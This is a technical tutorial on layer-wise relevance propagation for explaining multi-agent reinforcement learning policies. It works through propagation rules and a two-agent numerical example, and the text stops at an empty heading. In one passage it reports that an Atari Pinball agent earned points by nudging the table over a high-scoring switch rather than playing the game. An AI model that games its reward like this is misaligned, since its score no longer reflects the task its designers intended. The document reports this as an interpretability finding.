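# Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Multi-Agent Policies, and How Its Rules Are Designed

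## Agents, policies and the idea of relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network, such as the score of an action. It divides the output's value backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every input has a share, called its relevance, which can be negative. The relevances of all inputs for one decision make up a relevance map. A propagation rule is the formula that distributes a layer's relevance to that layer's own inputs, and different kinds of layer need different rules. Researchers developed LRP on image classifiers. Applying it to several agents that act together, each with its own partial view, raises further questions, including whose output to explain and whether an action was based on something the agent observed or something a teammate told it.

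### Agents that share a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard definitions. The agent's goal is to maximise its return, the reward it accumulates over time. Later rewards usually count for less, so with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The agent's policy is the function that maps a situation to an action, or to a probability for each action. The Q-value of an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. An agent with good Q-values needs no separate policy, because it can take the action with the highest value.

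Researchers mostly model teams as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes in full. The environment is in some state s, which the agents cannot observe directly. All agents act simultaneously, with each agent i choosing an action aᵢ. The next state depends, with some probability, on the current state and the joint action **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ), and each agent then receives an observation oᵢ, its own partial view. The team receives a single reward R(s, **a**). Because agents get no individual rewards, researchers face the problem of credit assignment, which is deciding how much of the team's reward or value is due to each agent.

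A single observation may leave out information an agent needs, so its policy generally uses its whole history hᵢ of observations and actions. A recurrent network condenses that history into a vector of numbers, the hidden state, which it carries from step to step. For the team, the Q-value becomes Q(**h**, **a**), the expected return when the agents take the joint action **a** after the joint history **h**.

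In a warehouse, one robot's cameras show an open aisle, while a second robot stands at the far end of the same aisle, in front of a fallen shelf. The first robot can learn of the shelf only if its teammate's behaviour reveals it or its teammate sends a message. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) describes learnt messages, which are usually vectors of numbers that encode what the sender observed or intends to do. Receivers may average the incoming vectors or place them side by side, which loses less information. When the messages are side by side, each sender has its own inputs, and adding up the relevance on those inputs gives a figure for that sender. Averaging mixes the senders before the rest of the network processes the messages, so the explanation must also go back through the averaging step.

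*Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one such network. It takes in the agent's observation, its previous hidden state and the messages that all agents sent at the last step. It outputs an action, a new message, a new hidden state and a set of on-off switches that determine which teammates the agent communicates with. Such an agent's action can therefore depend on its current observation, its memory or its teammates' messages, and attribution has to distinguish the three.

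Teams of language models fit the same description. Amato reports recent work in which an agent's observation is the prompt it receives and its action is the complete response it writes. Messages from other agents are then text inside the prompt.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), which takes its test scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, describes the usual training arrangement, in which the learning algorithm has access to the full state and every agent's history, while each learnt policy can use only its own agent's history. One way to use the extra information is to train a critic, a network that estimates the team's value from everything available in training and whose estimates guide policy updates. Other methods give each agent its own network for estimating Q-values and combine these values into a team value. VDN adds them up, while QMIX feeds them to a mixing network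 whose weights cannot be negative, so that a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's. Agents use neither the critic nor the mixing network after training.

A relevance map of the critic therefore explains only an estimate of the team's value. The robot stopped in the aisle because of its own policy, which never received most of the critic's inputs. The critic's estimate may also be wrong. Amato points out that critics that take the state in place of the agents' histories can be badly biased when the agents have only partial views, and a relevance map of a biased estimate would explain the bias too.

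### What an output rested on

Policies, Q-values, critics and mixers are in practice neural networks. A network consists of neurons in layers. Neuron j takes the outputs aᵢ of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight wᵢⱼ, adds up the products together with a constant bⱼ (the bias), and applies a non-linear function ρ:

aⱼ = ρ(Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ)

A common choice of ρ replaces negative sums by zero and leaves positive ones alone. Training consists of adjusting the weights and biases.

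Without ρ the whole network would amount to one weighted sum, and each input's contribution would be its value times its weight. Suppose the robot's score for "wait" were such a sum of two inputs. The strength of the teammate's warning is 10, with weight 0.5, and the urgency of the robot's own delivery is 1, with weight −2. The warning contributes 5 and the urgency −2, so the score is 3. With non-linear layers in between, this calculation no longer works, because what an input contributes depends on which neurons the other inputs have switched on. Attribution means working out how much each input contributed to the output of such a network. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies LRP to the way people walk, presents the method as a generalisation of the linear calculation to non-linear models.

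Attribution is only one kind of explanation. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers on explainable reinforcement learning according to whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions or a single action in a given situation. A relevance map explains a single action, so anyone who wants to know how the robot behaves in general has to compute and compare many maps.

### Dividing the output backwards

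Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in July 2015 in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They worked with image classifiers whose output f(x) is a single number, positive when the image x contains the target. They wanted to give every pixel a number, positive if the pixel was evidence for the target and negative if it was evidence against, so that the numbers add up to f(x).

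They get there one layer at a time. Their illustration is a network of seven neurons, with 1, 2 and 3 as inputs, 4, 5 and 6 in the middle and 7 as the output. Neuron 7 starts with the relevance f(x), and the procedure divides all of it among neurons 4, 5 and 6. Neuron 4 gets its input from neurons 1 and 2, so its relevance goes to those two. The relevance of neuron 5 goes to all three inputs and that of neuron 6 to neurons 2 and 3. Input 3 ends up with whatever came back to it from neurons 5 and 6 together. At every stage the total is the same:

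f(x) = R₄ + R₅ + R₆ = R₁ + R₂ + R₃

This property is conservation. (Real networks often fall a little short of it, because a bias term can absorb relevance that then reaches no input.)

Conservation alone does not determine how to divide relevance, as Bach and colleagues show with a counterexample that can be adapted to the robot. Suppose we divide its score of 3 by the absolute size of the contributions, which are 5 from the warning and −2 from the urgency of the delivery. The warning then receives 3 × 5/7, about 2.1, and the urgency about 0.9. These add up to 3, but the urgency now counts as a reason for waiting, when in fact it lowered the score. Relevances of 5 and −2 have the same total and the right signs. Their paper therefore defines LRP as a set of constraints rather than one algorithm, and any rule that satisfies them qualifies. The basic rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion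 to what each input added to its weighted sum. Most later work on LRP has gone into deciding when that rule is good enough and what to use when it is not.

One run of layer-wise relevance propagation explains one output. *What is relevant in a text document?*, an early application to text, runs the procedure once for each class a document could belong to, and the same word may count for one class and against another. Likewise, an agent's network has one relevance map for each action.

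LRP divides the output that the network actually produced among its inputs, in a single backward pass. It is easy to confuse with two older methods, gradients and input removal. A gradient measures how the output would change if an input moved slightly. In the example, the gradient is larger in magnitude for the urgency (−2) than for the warning (0.5), even though the warning supplied most of the score. Input removal measures what the output would have been without an input. It requires running the network again for each input, often on a situation unlike any in training.

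The best-known discovery made with such maps comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). An older type of image classifier (not a neural network, though LRP applies to it too) recognised horses very well on a standard test set. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in the lower left corner, and the relevance maps for those pictures were concentrated there. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, and when they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classification changed from car to horse. These edits are convincing evidence that the classifier relied on the tag, which the maps alone only suggested.

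The same paper contains an early use of LRP on policies. For a network that played the Atari game Pinball, the maps showed almost no relevance on the flippers late in training. Recorded games showed that this was because the agent scored by nudging the table so that the ball kept passing over a high-scoring switch. The researchers checked the map by watching play, which is a weaker test than changing the input, and the game had a single agent that saw the whole screen.

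### The proposal to use LRP on teams

In their February 2025 position paper, *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet propose applying the method to teams of agents. More generally, they argue for explaining trained networks as they are rather than building models that are interpretable from the start, an approach they doubt will scale to complex tasks with many agents.

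For credit assignment, they start from the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the difference an agent makes over all the teams it could join. It has a firm theoretical basis but can take a lot of computation. They suggest exploring LRP as an alternative, with propagation rules designed for the purpose. For agents that talk to each other in natural language, they suggest using AttnLRP, a set of rules for the attention layers of language models, to identify the key information in a conversation that an agent used for its prediction. They expect less insight where agents have learnt a code of their own, and the analysis may then be limited to looking for patterns or comparing the agents' internal representations.

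The paper reports no experiments. It calls its research directions "speculative", does not write down any of the special rules, and does not compare LRP with Shapley values on any team. Its argument that LRP takes less computation is plausible, since LRP needs one forward and one backward pass, while an exact Shapley value needs a figure for every possible subset of agents, and the number of subsets doubles with each agent added. But the saving is useful only if the two methods measure something similar, which is less clear. LRP divides the value that a network computed for the full team, whereas a Shapley value depends on what smaller teams would have achieved, which a single pass does not measure. Poupart and colleagues warn about the known shortcomings of relevance maps and, since nobody has the true explanation to compare against, ask for robust evaluation protocols before anyone relies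 on the results.

Following that advice, an analyst who wants to know why the warehouse robot stopped first chooses an output to explain, perhaps the score for "wait" or its lead over the score for "drive on". The analyst then chooses a rule for each type of layer in the robot's network, runs a forward pass and a backward pass, and checks whether the relevances still add up to the chosen output. Suppose most of the relevance is assigned to the teammate's message. The analyst tests the map by deleting the message, or replacing it with a harmless one, and running the policy again. If the score for waiting hardly changes, the rules or the choice of output need another look. If it drops, it is reasonable to interpret the map as showing that the robot stopped because of the message.

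## Choosing the output to explain and computing a first relevance map

A relevance map explains a single number, but a team of agents computes many. The warehouse robot's policy scores each action, and a critic estimates a value for the whole team. Researchers worked out how to choose which number to explain by studying image classifiers, language models and single agents that play games. For teams, the choice has to be based on each network's inputs and what it computes.

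### Which number to explain

A policy that picks from a list of actions usually computes a score s for each one and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(a) = exp(s(a)) / Σ_b exp(s(b))

The sum runs over all actions b. LRP usually starts from the score before the softmax. The gait study removes any final softmax layer first, and the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also explains the pre-softmax score. One reason is that probabilities level off as scores grow. If "wait" scores 10 and "drive on" scores 0, the robot waits with probability 0.99995, and doubling the score for "wait" hardly changes that, however much extra evidence the higher score reflects.

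Adding 100 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a single score does not determine what the robot does. If the scores are 103 and 102, a map of the 103 would mostly account for the hundred points that both actions share. The difference s(wait) − s(drive on) does have a fixed meaning, because it is the logarithm of the ratio of the two actions' probabilities. An analyst who wants to know why the robot waited rather than drove on should explain this difference.

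Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, did this with language models that had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. They explained the score of the predicted form minus the score of the other. Words that make the verb likely in either form raise both scores, so their contributions tend to cancel, leaving the words that led the model to choose singular or plural.

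Agents trained by Q-learning have no softmax to remove. The Atari networks that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined output one Q-value per action, so the relevances are in units of expected return. But in a strong position every action has a high Q-value, so a map of the best one may mostly explain why the position is strong, which is useful for understanding why the agent expects to do well. The difference between two Q-values is again the better target for explaining why the agent chose one action over the other.

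The critic's team value is the right output to explain for questions about the team's prospects, including how much each agent contributes to them. Questions about one agent's action require explaining the policy's output, because the critic receives inputs that the policy does not. For example, a teammate's battery level may get a large negative share of the team value even though the robot's policy never receives it. The critic's relevance map may still suggest what training encouraged, because the critic influenced the policy during training.

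### Sorting the inputs by source

The analyst also has to decide which inputs belong together. For the warehouse robot, natural groups are its own state, its memory, what it observes of each teammate, and each teammate's message. The relevance of a group G is the sum over its members:

R_G = Σ_{i in G} R_i

If every input belongs to exactly one group, the groups' relevances add up to the same total as the inputs' relevances. A teammate that the robot both sees and hears from can be one group, which gives the teammate's total relevance, or two, which separate what the robot saw from what the teammate told it. It is safer to choose the groups before looking at the map, because relevances of +5 and −5 in the same group add up to zero and make the group look as if it had played no part.

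Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped inputs in a similar way for the game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. They divided the mean relevance of the pixels belonging to the ball, the paddle or the tunnel dug through the bricks by the mean over the whole frame, and tracked these ratios over six training runs. Relevance was concentrated on the ball at first, then the paddle gained relevance, and late in training relevance moved to the corners of the field, where the agent had learnt to dig tunnels. Means make objects of different sizes comparable, but they do not add up to the output, so sums are better for working out how much of a score came from each teammate.

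### The epsilon rule

With an output and groups chosen, the remaining choice is a propagation rule. The basic one needs only quantities from the forward pass: the outputs aᵢ of one layer, the weights wᵢⱼ and biases bⱼ, and the weighted sum of each neuron j in the next layer before the non-linear function,

zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ

Write Rⱼ for the relevance that neuron j already holds. The epsilon rule gives neuron i

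Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ))] Rⱼ

where ε is a small positive constant and sign(zⱼ) is 1 or −1, with 1 for a sum of exactly zero. The fraction in brackets is the part of neuron j's sum that came from neuron i. With ε = 0 the rule is LRP-0. The non-linear function needs no division, because it has a single input and a single output, and the relevance passes through it unchanged.

If there are no biases and ε is zero, the fractions for each neuron j add up to 1, and conservation holds exactly:

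Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ = f(x)

Here i runs over all neurons of one layer, j over all neurons of the next, and f(x) is the output being explained for the input x.

The constant ε limits the size of relevance scores when a neuron's contributions sum to nearly zero. Take a neuron with contributions 5 and −4.99, so that z = 0.01. If it applies the sigmoid function, which turns 0.01 into about 0.50, and passes that on with weight 1, LRP-0 divides a relevance of 0.50 by 0.01, and the two inputs receive about 251 and −251. With ε = 0.1 they receive about 23 and −23, and ε absorbs most of the 0.50. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes the same absorption where contributions are weak or contradictory, and adds that a large ε keeps only the most salient factors.

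The sign in the denominator is easy to overlook. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which applies the rule to networks trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a small model of chaotic motion, writes the formula with a plain +ε. That denominator is zero when the weighted sum is exactly −ε.

### A network with two agents

The following network is invented for the calculation and has never learnt a task. Agent 1 supplies x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and agent 2 supplies x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1. The output Q can stand for the critic's team value, or for agent 1's value of an action if agent 2's numbers reach it as a message. The two hidden neurons use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative sums by zero, and there are no biases:

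h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − x₃) = ReLU(2 + 2 − 1) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃ + x₄) = ReLU(2 + 1 + 1) = 4

Q = 2h₁ − h₂ = 6 − 4 = 2

The backward pass starts with the relevance of the output, 2. Neuron h₁ contributed 6 to a sum of 2, so it receives (6/2) × 2 = 6. Neuron h₂ contributed −4 and receives −4.

The next step divides h₁'s relevance of 6 among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to its weighted sum. That sum is 3, with 2 from x₁, 2 from x₂ and −1 from x₃, so they receive 4, 4 and −2. The weighted sum of h₂ is 4, with 2 from x₂ and 1 each from x₃ and x₄. Its relevance is −4, so x₂ receives −2 and x₃ and x₄ receive −1 each.

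| Input | Value | Relevance through h₁ | Relevance through h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (agent 1) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| x₂ (agent 1) | 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| x₃ (agent 2) | 1 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| x₄ (agent 2) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | | 6 | −4 | 2 |

Agent 1 has a relevance of 6 and agent 2 has a relevance of −4, which add up to the network's output of 2. With ε = 0.1, the inputs would receive about 3.69, 1.83, −2.77 and −0.93. These add up to about 1.81, so the stabiliser absorbs 0.19, or 9% of the output.

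Biases absorb relevance too. Bach and colleagues treat a bias as an extra neuron that is always on, and under the epsilon rule that neuron keeps its share. If we add a constant of 1 to the output, so that Q = 3, h₁ and h₂ still receive 6 and −4, and the bias keeps the remaining 1. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) mention two ways to avoid this loss. Spreading the bias's share equally gives 6.5 and −3.5. Leaving the bias out of the denominator gives 9 and −6, which adds up to 3 but makes both neurons look 50% more important than before. This can matter a great deal for a critic, since a network that predicts returns of around 100 may get much of that value from its biases. It seems better to leave the bias its share and report how much it absorbed.

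Arras and colleagues use the same fact to test the code. With all biases set to zero and a tiny ε, the input relevances should add up to the output. If they do not, the implementation probably has a mistake.

### Why LRP-0 equals gradient times input

The four relevances can also be computed without LRP. As long as both hidden neurons are on, the network is equivalent to

Q = 2(2x₁ + x₂ − x₃) − (x₂ + x₃ + x₄) = 4x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃ − x₄

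The gradient of Q is therefore 4, 1, −3 and −1. Multiplying each entry by its input gives 4, 2, −3 and −1, the same map.

This holds for every ReLU network without biases, whatever its depth. Suppose each neuron j in some layer has relevance aⱼ·∂f/∂aⱼ, its output times the derivative of f with respect to that output. The final output satisfies this because its derivative with respect to itself is 1. A neuron that is off has aⱼ = 0, so its relevance is zero, and the gradient through it is also zero. For a neuron that is on, aⱼ = zⱼ, so the zⱼ in the denominator of LRP-0 cancels the aⱼ in the relevance, and neuron i receives aᵢwᵢⱼ·∂f/∂aⱼ from it. Summing over the neurons that are on gives aᵢ·∂f/∂aᵢ by the chain rule. The same argument then applies to each lower layer, down to the inputs.

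*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) and *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) both prove this equivalence, and the second paper's proof also covers networks with max-pooling. Both proofs allow biases, provided that each zⱼ includes its bias. The map then still equals gradient times input, but it no longer adds up to the output.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, extend the result to other non-linear functions. If ε is negligible, the epsilon rule amounts to gradient times input, except that the ratio ρ(z)/z replaces the slope of the non-linear function ρ at each neuron. For ReLU the two are the same. For tanh, which flattens out towards −1 and 1, they can differ greatly. At z = 2 the slope is 0.07 and the ratio is 0.48, so a nearly saturated neuron passes on much more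 relevance than it would under gradient times input. For the sigmoid, whose value at zero is 0.5, the ratio grows without limit as z approaches zero. In their experiments, the epsilon rule failed to give meaningful maps on sigmoid networks.

For a small ReLU policy, a first relevance map therefore takes one gradient computation and one multiplication, with no special software. LRP-0 also has the same problems as gradients, which Achtibat and colleagues describe as noisy in deep networks. Other rules, such as the gamma rule, would divide the same Q differently.

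### Removing an agent

The obvious way to check agent 1's relevance of 6 is to take agent 1 away. The leave-one-out score of a group G is the change in the output when the group's inputs are replaced by some baseline, here zero:

L_G = f(x) − f(x with the inputs in G set to zero)

Setting agent 1's inputs to zero makes the weighted sum of h₁ equal to −1, so h₁ outputs 0. Neuron h₂ outputs 2 and Q becomes −2. Agent 1's leave-one-out score is therefore 2 − (−2) = 4. With agent 2's inputs at zero, h₁ is 4, h₂ is 2 and Q is 6, so agent 2's score is 2 − 6 = −4.

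The relevance and the leave-one-out score agree for agent 2. For agent 1 the relevance is 6 and the leave-one-out score is 4, because h₁ switches off when agent 1 is left out. LRP-0 uses the network's slope in the actual situation, where h₁ is on. If h₁ were linear, leaving out agent 1 would lower it to −1 and Q to −4, for a leave-one-out score of 6. The ReLU instead stops h₁ at 0, and the weight of 2 turns this difference of 1 into the gap of 2.

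Removing inputs one at a time does not reveal that the map overstates how much Q falls without agent 1. Zeroing x₁ alone lowers Q by 4 and zeroing x₂ alone lowers it by 2, each matching the input's relevance, and the same holds for x₃ and x₄. For 13 of the 15 possible sets of inputs, the leave-one-out score equals the sum of the relevances. The two exceptions remove both of agent 1's inputs but keep x₃, and these are the only cases in which the weighted sum of h₁ turns negative.

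Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the attribution methods they study, including leave-one-out on single inputs, can match the effect of removing every possible set of inputs unless the network behaves linearly. One score per input cannot fully capture how inputs act together. Leave-one-out scores also do not divide the output among the inputs. Here the two agents' scores of 4 and −4 add up to 0, while the output was 2. Large-scale tests compare attribution scores with the effects of removal over many inputs and removals.

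The leave-one-out score also depends on the baseline. Zero may be a real position in the warehouse rather than the absence of one. Sarpong and Commey list alternatives such as the average input or values drawn from the training data. If agent 2's inputs average 0.5 each and the analyst replaces them with that average instead of zero, Q becomes 4 and agent 2's score is −2 instead of −4.

LRP-0 and the epsilon rule involve no such choice, but they always assign zero relevance to an input of zero, because it contributes nothing to any sum. If a teammate's silence reaches the robot as a row of zeros, it can never receive relevance, even if the robot drove on because nobody warned it. Replacing the silence with a typical warning and running the policy again would reveal the dependence.

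### Negative shares and other situations

Agent 2's −4 means that its inputs together lowered this output in this situation, not that agent 2 acted badly. If Q is the value of "drive on" and agent 2 has sent a warning about the fallen shelf, a useful message should produce a negative share. A total can also hide parts of the opposite sign. For example, input x₂ raised Q through h₁ and lowered it through h₂, but the map shows only the balance of 2. Percentages are best avoided here because agent 1 would get 300% of the output and agent 2 would get −200%.

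A share can also reflect something that doesn't affect the choice of action. Suppose the network has a second output for a rival action, Q′ = h₁ − h₂ = −1. LRP-0 gives its inputs 2, 0, −2 and −1. Because the rule takes its fractions from the forward pass alone, the map for the lead, Q − Q′ = 3, is the first map minus the second: 2, 2, −1 and 0. Agent 2's share shrinks from −4 to −1 because its share of Q′ was −3, and x₄, which has −1 in both maps, had no influence on the choice.

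These figures apply to only one joint situation. If agent 2's x₃ rises from 1 to 5, h₁ switches off, h₂ is 8 and Q is −8. The relevances are then 0, −2, −5 and −1, so agent 1's share falls from 6 to −2 although its own inputs are unchanged. The first map is accurate for the original situation but would be a poor guide to this one.

Removing inputs also doesn't show what would happen if a teammate were really absent. It changes only the numbers that enter the network, whereas without the teammate, the robot's cameras in the warehouse would show a different scene. Sarpong and Commey make the general point that attributions support causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data arise, which researchers seldom state.

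## Rules for dense, convolutional and recurrent layers

LRP-0 worked well on the two-agent network, which has only two hidden neurons. It has more difficulty with deep networks because, on ReLU networks, it amounts to gradient times input. A ReLU network is linear within each region of input space where the same neurons stay active, so its gradient is constant inside a region and jumps at the border. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, note that the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, making each one very small. If the warehouse robot rolls forward by a centimetre, its inputs may cross several borders, and the LRP-0 map for "wait" may change a lot while the score hardly changes.

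In wide layers, where a neuron may sum hundreds of inputs, contributions can nearly cancel and produce very large relevance scores. The epsilon rule limits these scores only by absorbing some of the relevance. The first layer differs because its inputs do not come from ReLUs. A velocity can be negative, a pixel has a maximum value, and zero may be an ordinary value for both. For these reasons, analysts usually choose a rule for each layer.

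### Extra weight for positive contributions

The gamma rule enlarges positive weights before it divides:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺)] Rⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, k runs over all inputs of neuron j, and γ sets how strongly the rule favours positive contributions. With γ = 0, the rule is LRP-0. Neurons that receive ReLU outputs have non-negative inputs, so a larger γ can only raise the denominator. For an active neuron, this moves the denominator away from zero and keeps both the positive and the negative shares small.

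In the two-agent network, the output Q = 2 has contributions of 6 from h₁ and −4 from h₂. Setting γ = 1 doubles the positive contribution to 12 and raises the sum to 8, so h₁ receives (12/8) × 2 = 3 and h₂ receives −1. The contributions to h₁ become 4, 4 and −1, so x₁ and x₂ receive 12/7 each and x₃ receives −3/7. The contributions to h₂ are all positive, so doubling them leaves their shares unchanged, and x₂ receives −0.5 while x₃ and x₄ receive −0.25 each. In total, agent 1 receives about 2.93 and agent 2 about −0.93.

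As γ grows without limit, the gamma rule turns into the z-plus rule, which divides relevance among positive contributions only:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺] Rⱼ

In the example, h₁ receives all of the output's relevance of 2 and passes 1 each to x₁ and x₂. Agent 1 has a relevance of 2 and agent 2 has 0.

Bach and colleagues proposed the alpha-beta rule, which divides positive and negative contributions separately:

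Rᵢ = Σⱼ [α(aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ(aₖwₖⱼ)⁺ − β(aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / Σₖ(aₖwₖⱼ)⁻] Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

The superscripts mark the positive and negative contributions. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule is z-plus for layers with non-negative inputs. With α = 2 and β = 1, negative contributions also count, but the rule does not conserve relevance at a neuron that has none. Neuron h₂, for example, receives a relevance of −2, but its β term is zero and its α term passes on −4. The relevance of the four inputs then adds up to 0 instead of 2. One fix is to use α = 1 for such neurons, as in the last row here.

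| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 6 | −4 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 2.68 | 1.54 | −1.64 | −0.57 | 4.21 | −2.21 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.71 | 1.21 | −0.68 | −0.25 | 2.93 | −0.93 |
| z-plus | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | 3 | −4.5 | −0.5 | 7 | −5 |

Every row adds up to 2, so we can't use conservation to choose between them. Leave-one-out scores don't give a clear choice either. They were 4 for agent 1 and −4 for agent 2, and the gamma rule with γ = 0.25 comes close only for agent 1.

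Agent 2's inputs did lower Q, though, and z-plus does not show this at all. It can even attribute a drop in Q to the wrong agent. If x₃ rises from 1 to 2, h₁ falls to 2, h₂ rises to 5 and Q drops from 2 to −1. Agent 2 caused the whole drop, yet z-plus still assigns 0 to agent 2 and −1 to agent 1, whose inputs did not change.

In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) acknowledge that a purely positive map relies on the assumption that the model contains no contradictory evidence. That assumption is often acceptable for locating a cat in a photograph. It suits a team badly, since one robot's sensors may favour driving on while a teammate's warning counts against it. The epsilon rule or a small γ is a better choice for finding out whether a teammate's message supported or opposed an action. Even then, the size of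 a negative share depends on γ as well as on the network, so shares are comparable only under the same setting.

The gamma rule can also reverse the signs of relevance scores when the explained output is negative, as Q-values often are. The rival action's value Q′ = h₁ − h₂ was 3 − 4 = −1. With γ = 1 the contributions become 6 and −4, and their sum, which is the rule's denominator, changes from −1 to 2. Neuron h₁, which raised Q′, now receives −3, and h₂, which lowered it, receives 2. With γ = 1/3 the denominator is zero. LRP-0 or the epsilon rule is therefore safer in the output layer, with the gamma rule kept for hidden layers.

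All these formulas also apply to convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across an image or a map of the warehouse, because such a layer is a dense layer in which most weights are zero and many of the others are equal. Sum-pooling, which adds up neighbouring outputs, is a linear layer with weights of 1. Max-pooling passes on only the largest output, and the usual rule sends all the relevance to the neuron that produced it.

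### Deriving z-plus by Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues developed Deep Taylor decomposition to give LRP rules a firmer basis than trial and error. It approximates each neuron's relevance by a linear function around a reference point where that relevance is zero.

Take one ReLU neuron and suppose that its relevance equals its output, which is positive:

R(x) = max(0, Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b)

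Choose a reference point x̃ at which the neuron is just about to switch on, so that Σᵢ wᵢx̃ᵢ + b = 0. Between x̃ and x the function is linear with slopes wᵢ. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value and slope at one point, is therefore exact:

R(x) = R(x̃) + Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) = Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

Each term of the last sum is one input's share. But many points satisfy the condition on x̃, so the derivation has to pick one. It starts at x and moves along a chosen direction v, which gives x̃ = x − tv. Putting this into the condition yields t = R(x) / Σₖ wₖvₖ, and the share becomes

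Rᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) = [wᵢvᵢ / Σₖ wₖvₖ] R(x)

The z-plus rule follows from moving only the inputs with positive weights, each in proportion to its value, so vᵢ = xᵢ if wᵢ is positive and vᵢ = 0 otherwise.

For h₁ the weights are 2, 1 and −1 and the inputs are 1, 2 and 1. The direction is v = (1, 2, 0), so Σₖ wₖvₖ = 4 and t = 3/4. The reference point is (0.25, 0.5, 1), where the weighted sum is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. The shares are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which add up to h₁ = 3. Agent 2's input x₃ receives no relevance because its value at the reference point is the same as its actual value.

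The bias only affects how far the reference point is from x. With b = −1, h₁ is 2, t is 1/2 and the reference point is (0.5, 1, 1). The inputs receive all the relevance, in shares of 1 and 1, whereas the epsilon rule would assign −1 to the bias. A large positive bias can move the reference point outside the range of ReLU outputs. With b = 2 it is (−0.25, −0.5, 1), and no ReLU in an earlier layer could output the first two values.

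To apply this to every layer, Montavon and colleagues assume that a neuron's relevance is its output times a positive constant. The constant cancels in the fraction, so the rule is the same at every depth.

### Rules for the first layer

Other directions v give other rules. With v = x the result is LRP-0. If v equals the weights themselves, x̃ is the nearest possible reference point and the result is the w-squared rule:

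Rᵢ = Σⱼ [wᵢⱼ² / Σₖ wₖⱼ²] Rⱼ

This rule is meant for inputs that can take any real value, such as velocities. For h₁ = 3, it gives x₁, x₂ and x₃ relevances of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The fraction does not depend on the inputs' values, so a strong warning from a teammate gets the same fraction as a weak one. This makes the rule a poor choice for messages.

Inputs with known limits, such as pixels, allow a more specific reference point. Let lᵢ be the lowest and uᵢ the highest possible value of input i. Taking vᵢ = xᵢ − lᵢ for positive weights and vᵢ = xᵢ − uᵢ for negative ones moves each input towards the limit at which it would lower the neuron's sum the most. The bounded-input rule is then

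Rᵢ = Σⱼ [(xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − uᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σₖ (xₖwₖⱼ − lₖwₖⱼ⁺ − uₖwₖⱼ⁻)] Rⱼ

where wᵢⱼ⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. Suppose all inputs lie between 0 and 3. For h₁ the direction is (1, 2, −2), the reference point is (0.5, 1, 2), and the three inputs receive 1 each. Input x₃ has a negative weight and lowered h₁, yet its share is positive, because the rule compares the actual warning of 1 with a stronger warning of 2. LRP-0 compares it with no warning at all and gives it −1.

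With this comparison, a silent teammate's zeros can receive relevance, which is impossible under LRP-0 and the epsilon rule. When x₃ is 0, h₁ is 4 and the silence receives 4 × 3/7 of that, or about 1.7. This share reflects that h₁ is high partly because no warning came. Its sign depends on which alternative the analyst assumes, so a report should state the limits it used.

### What is wrong with the derivation

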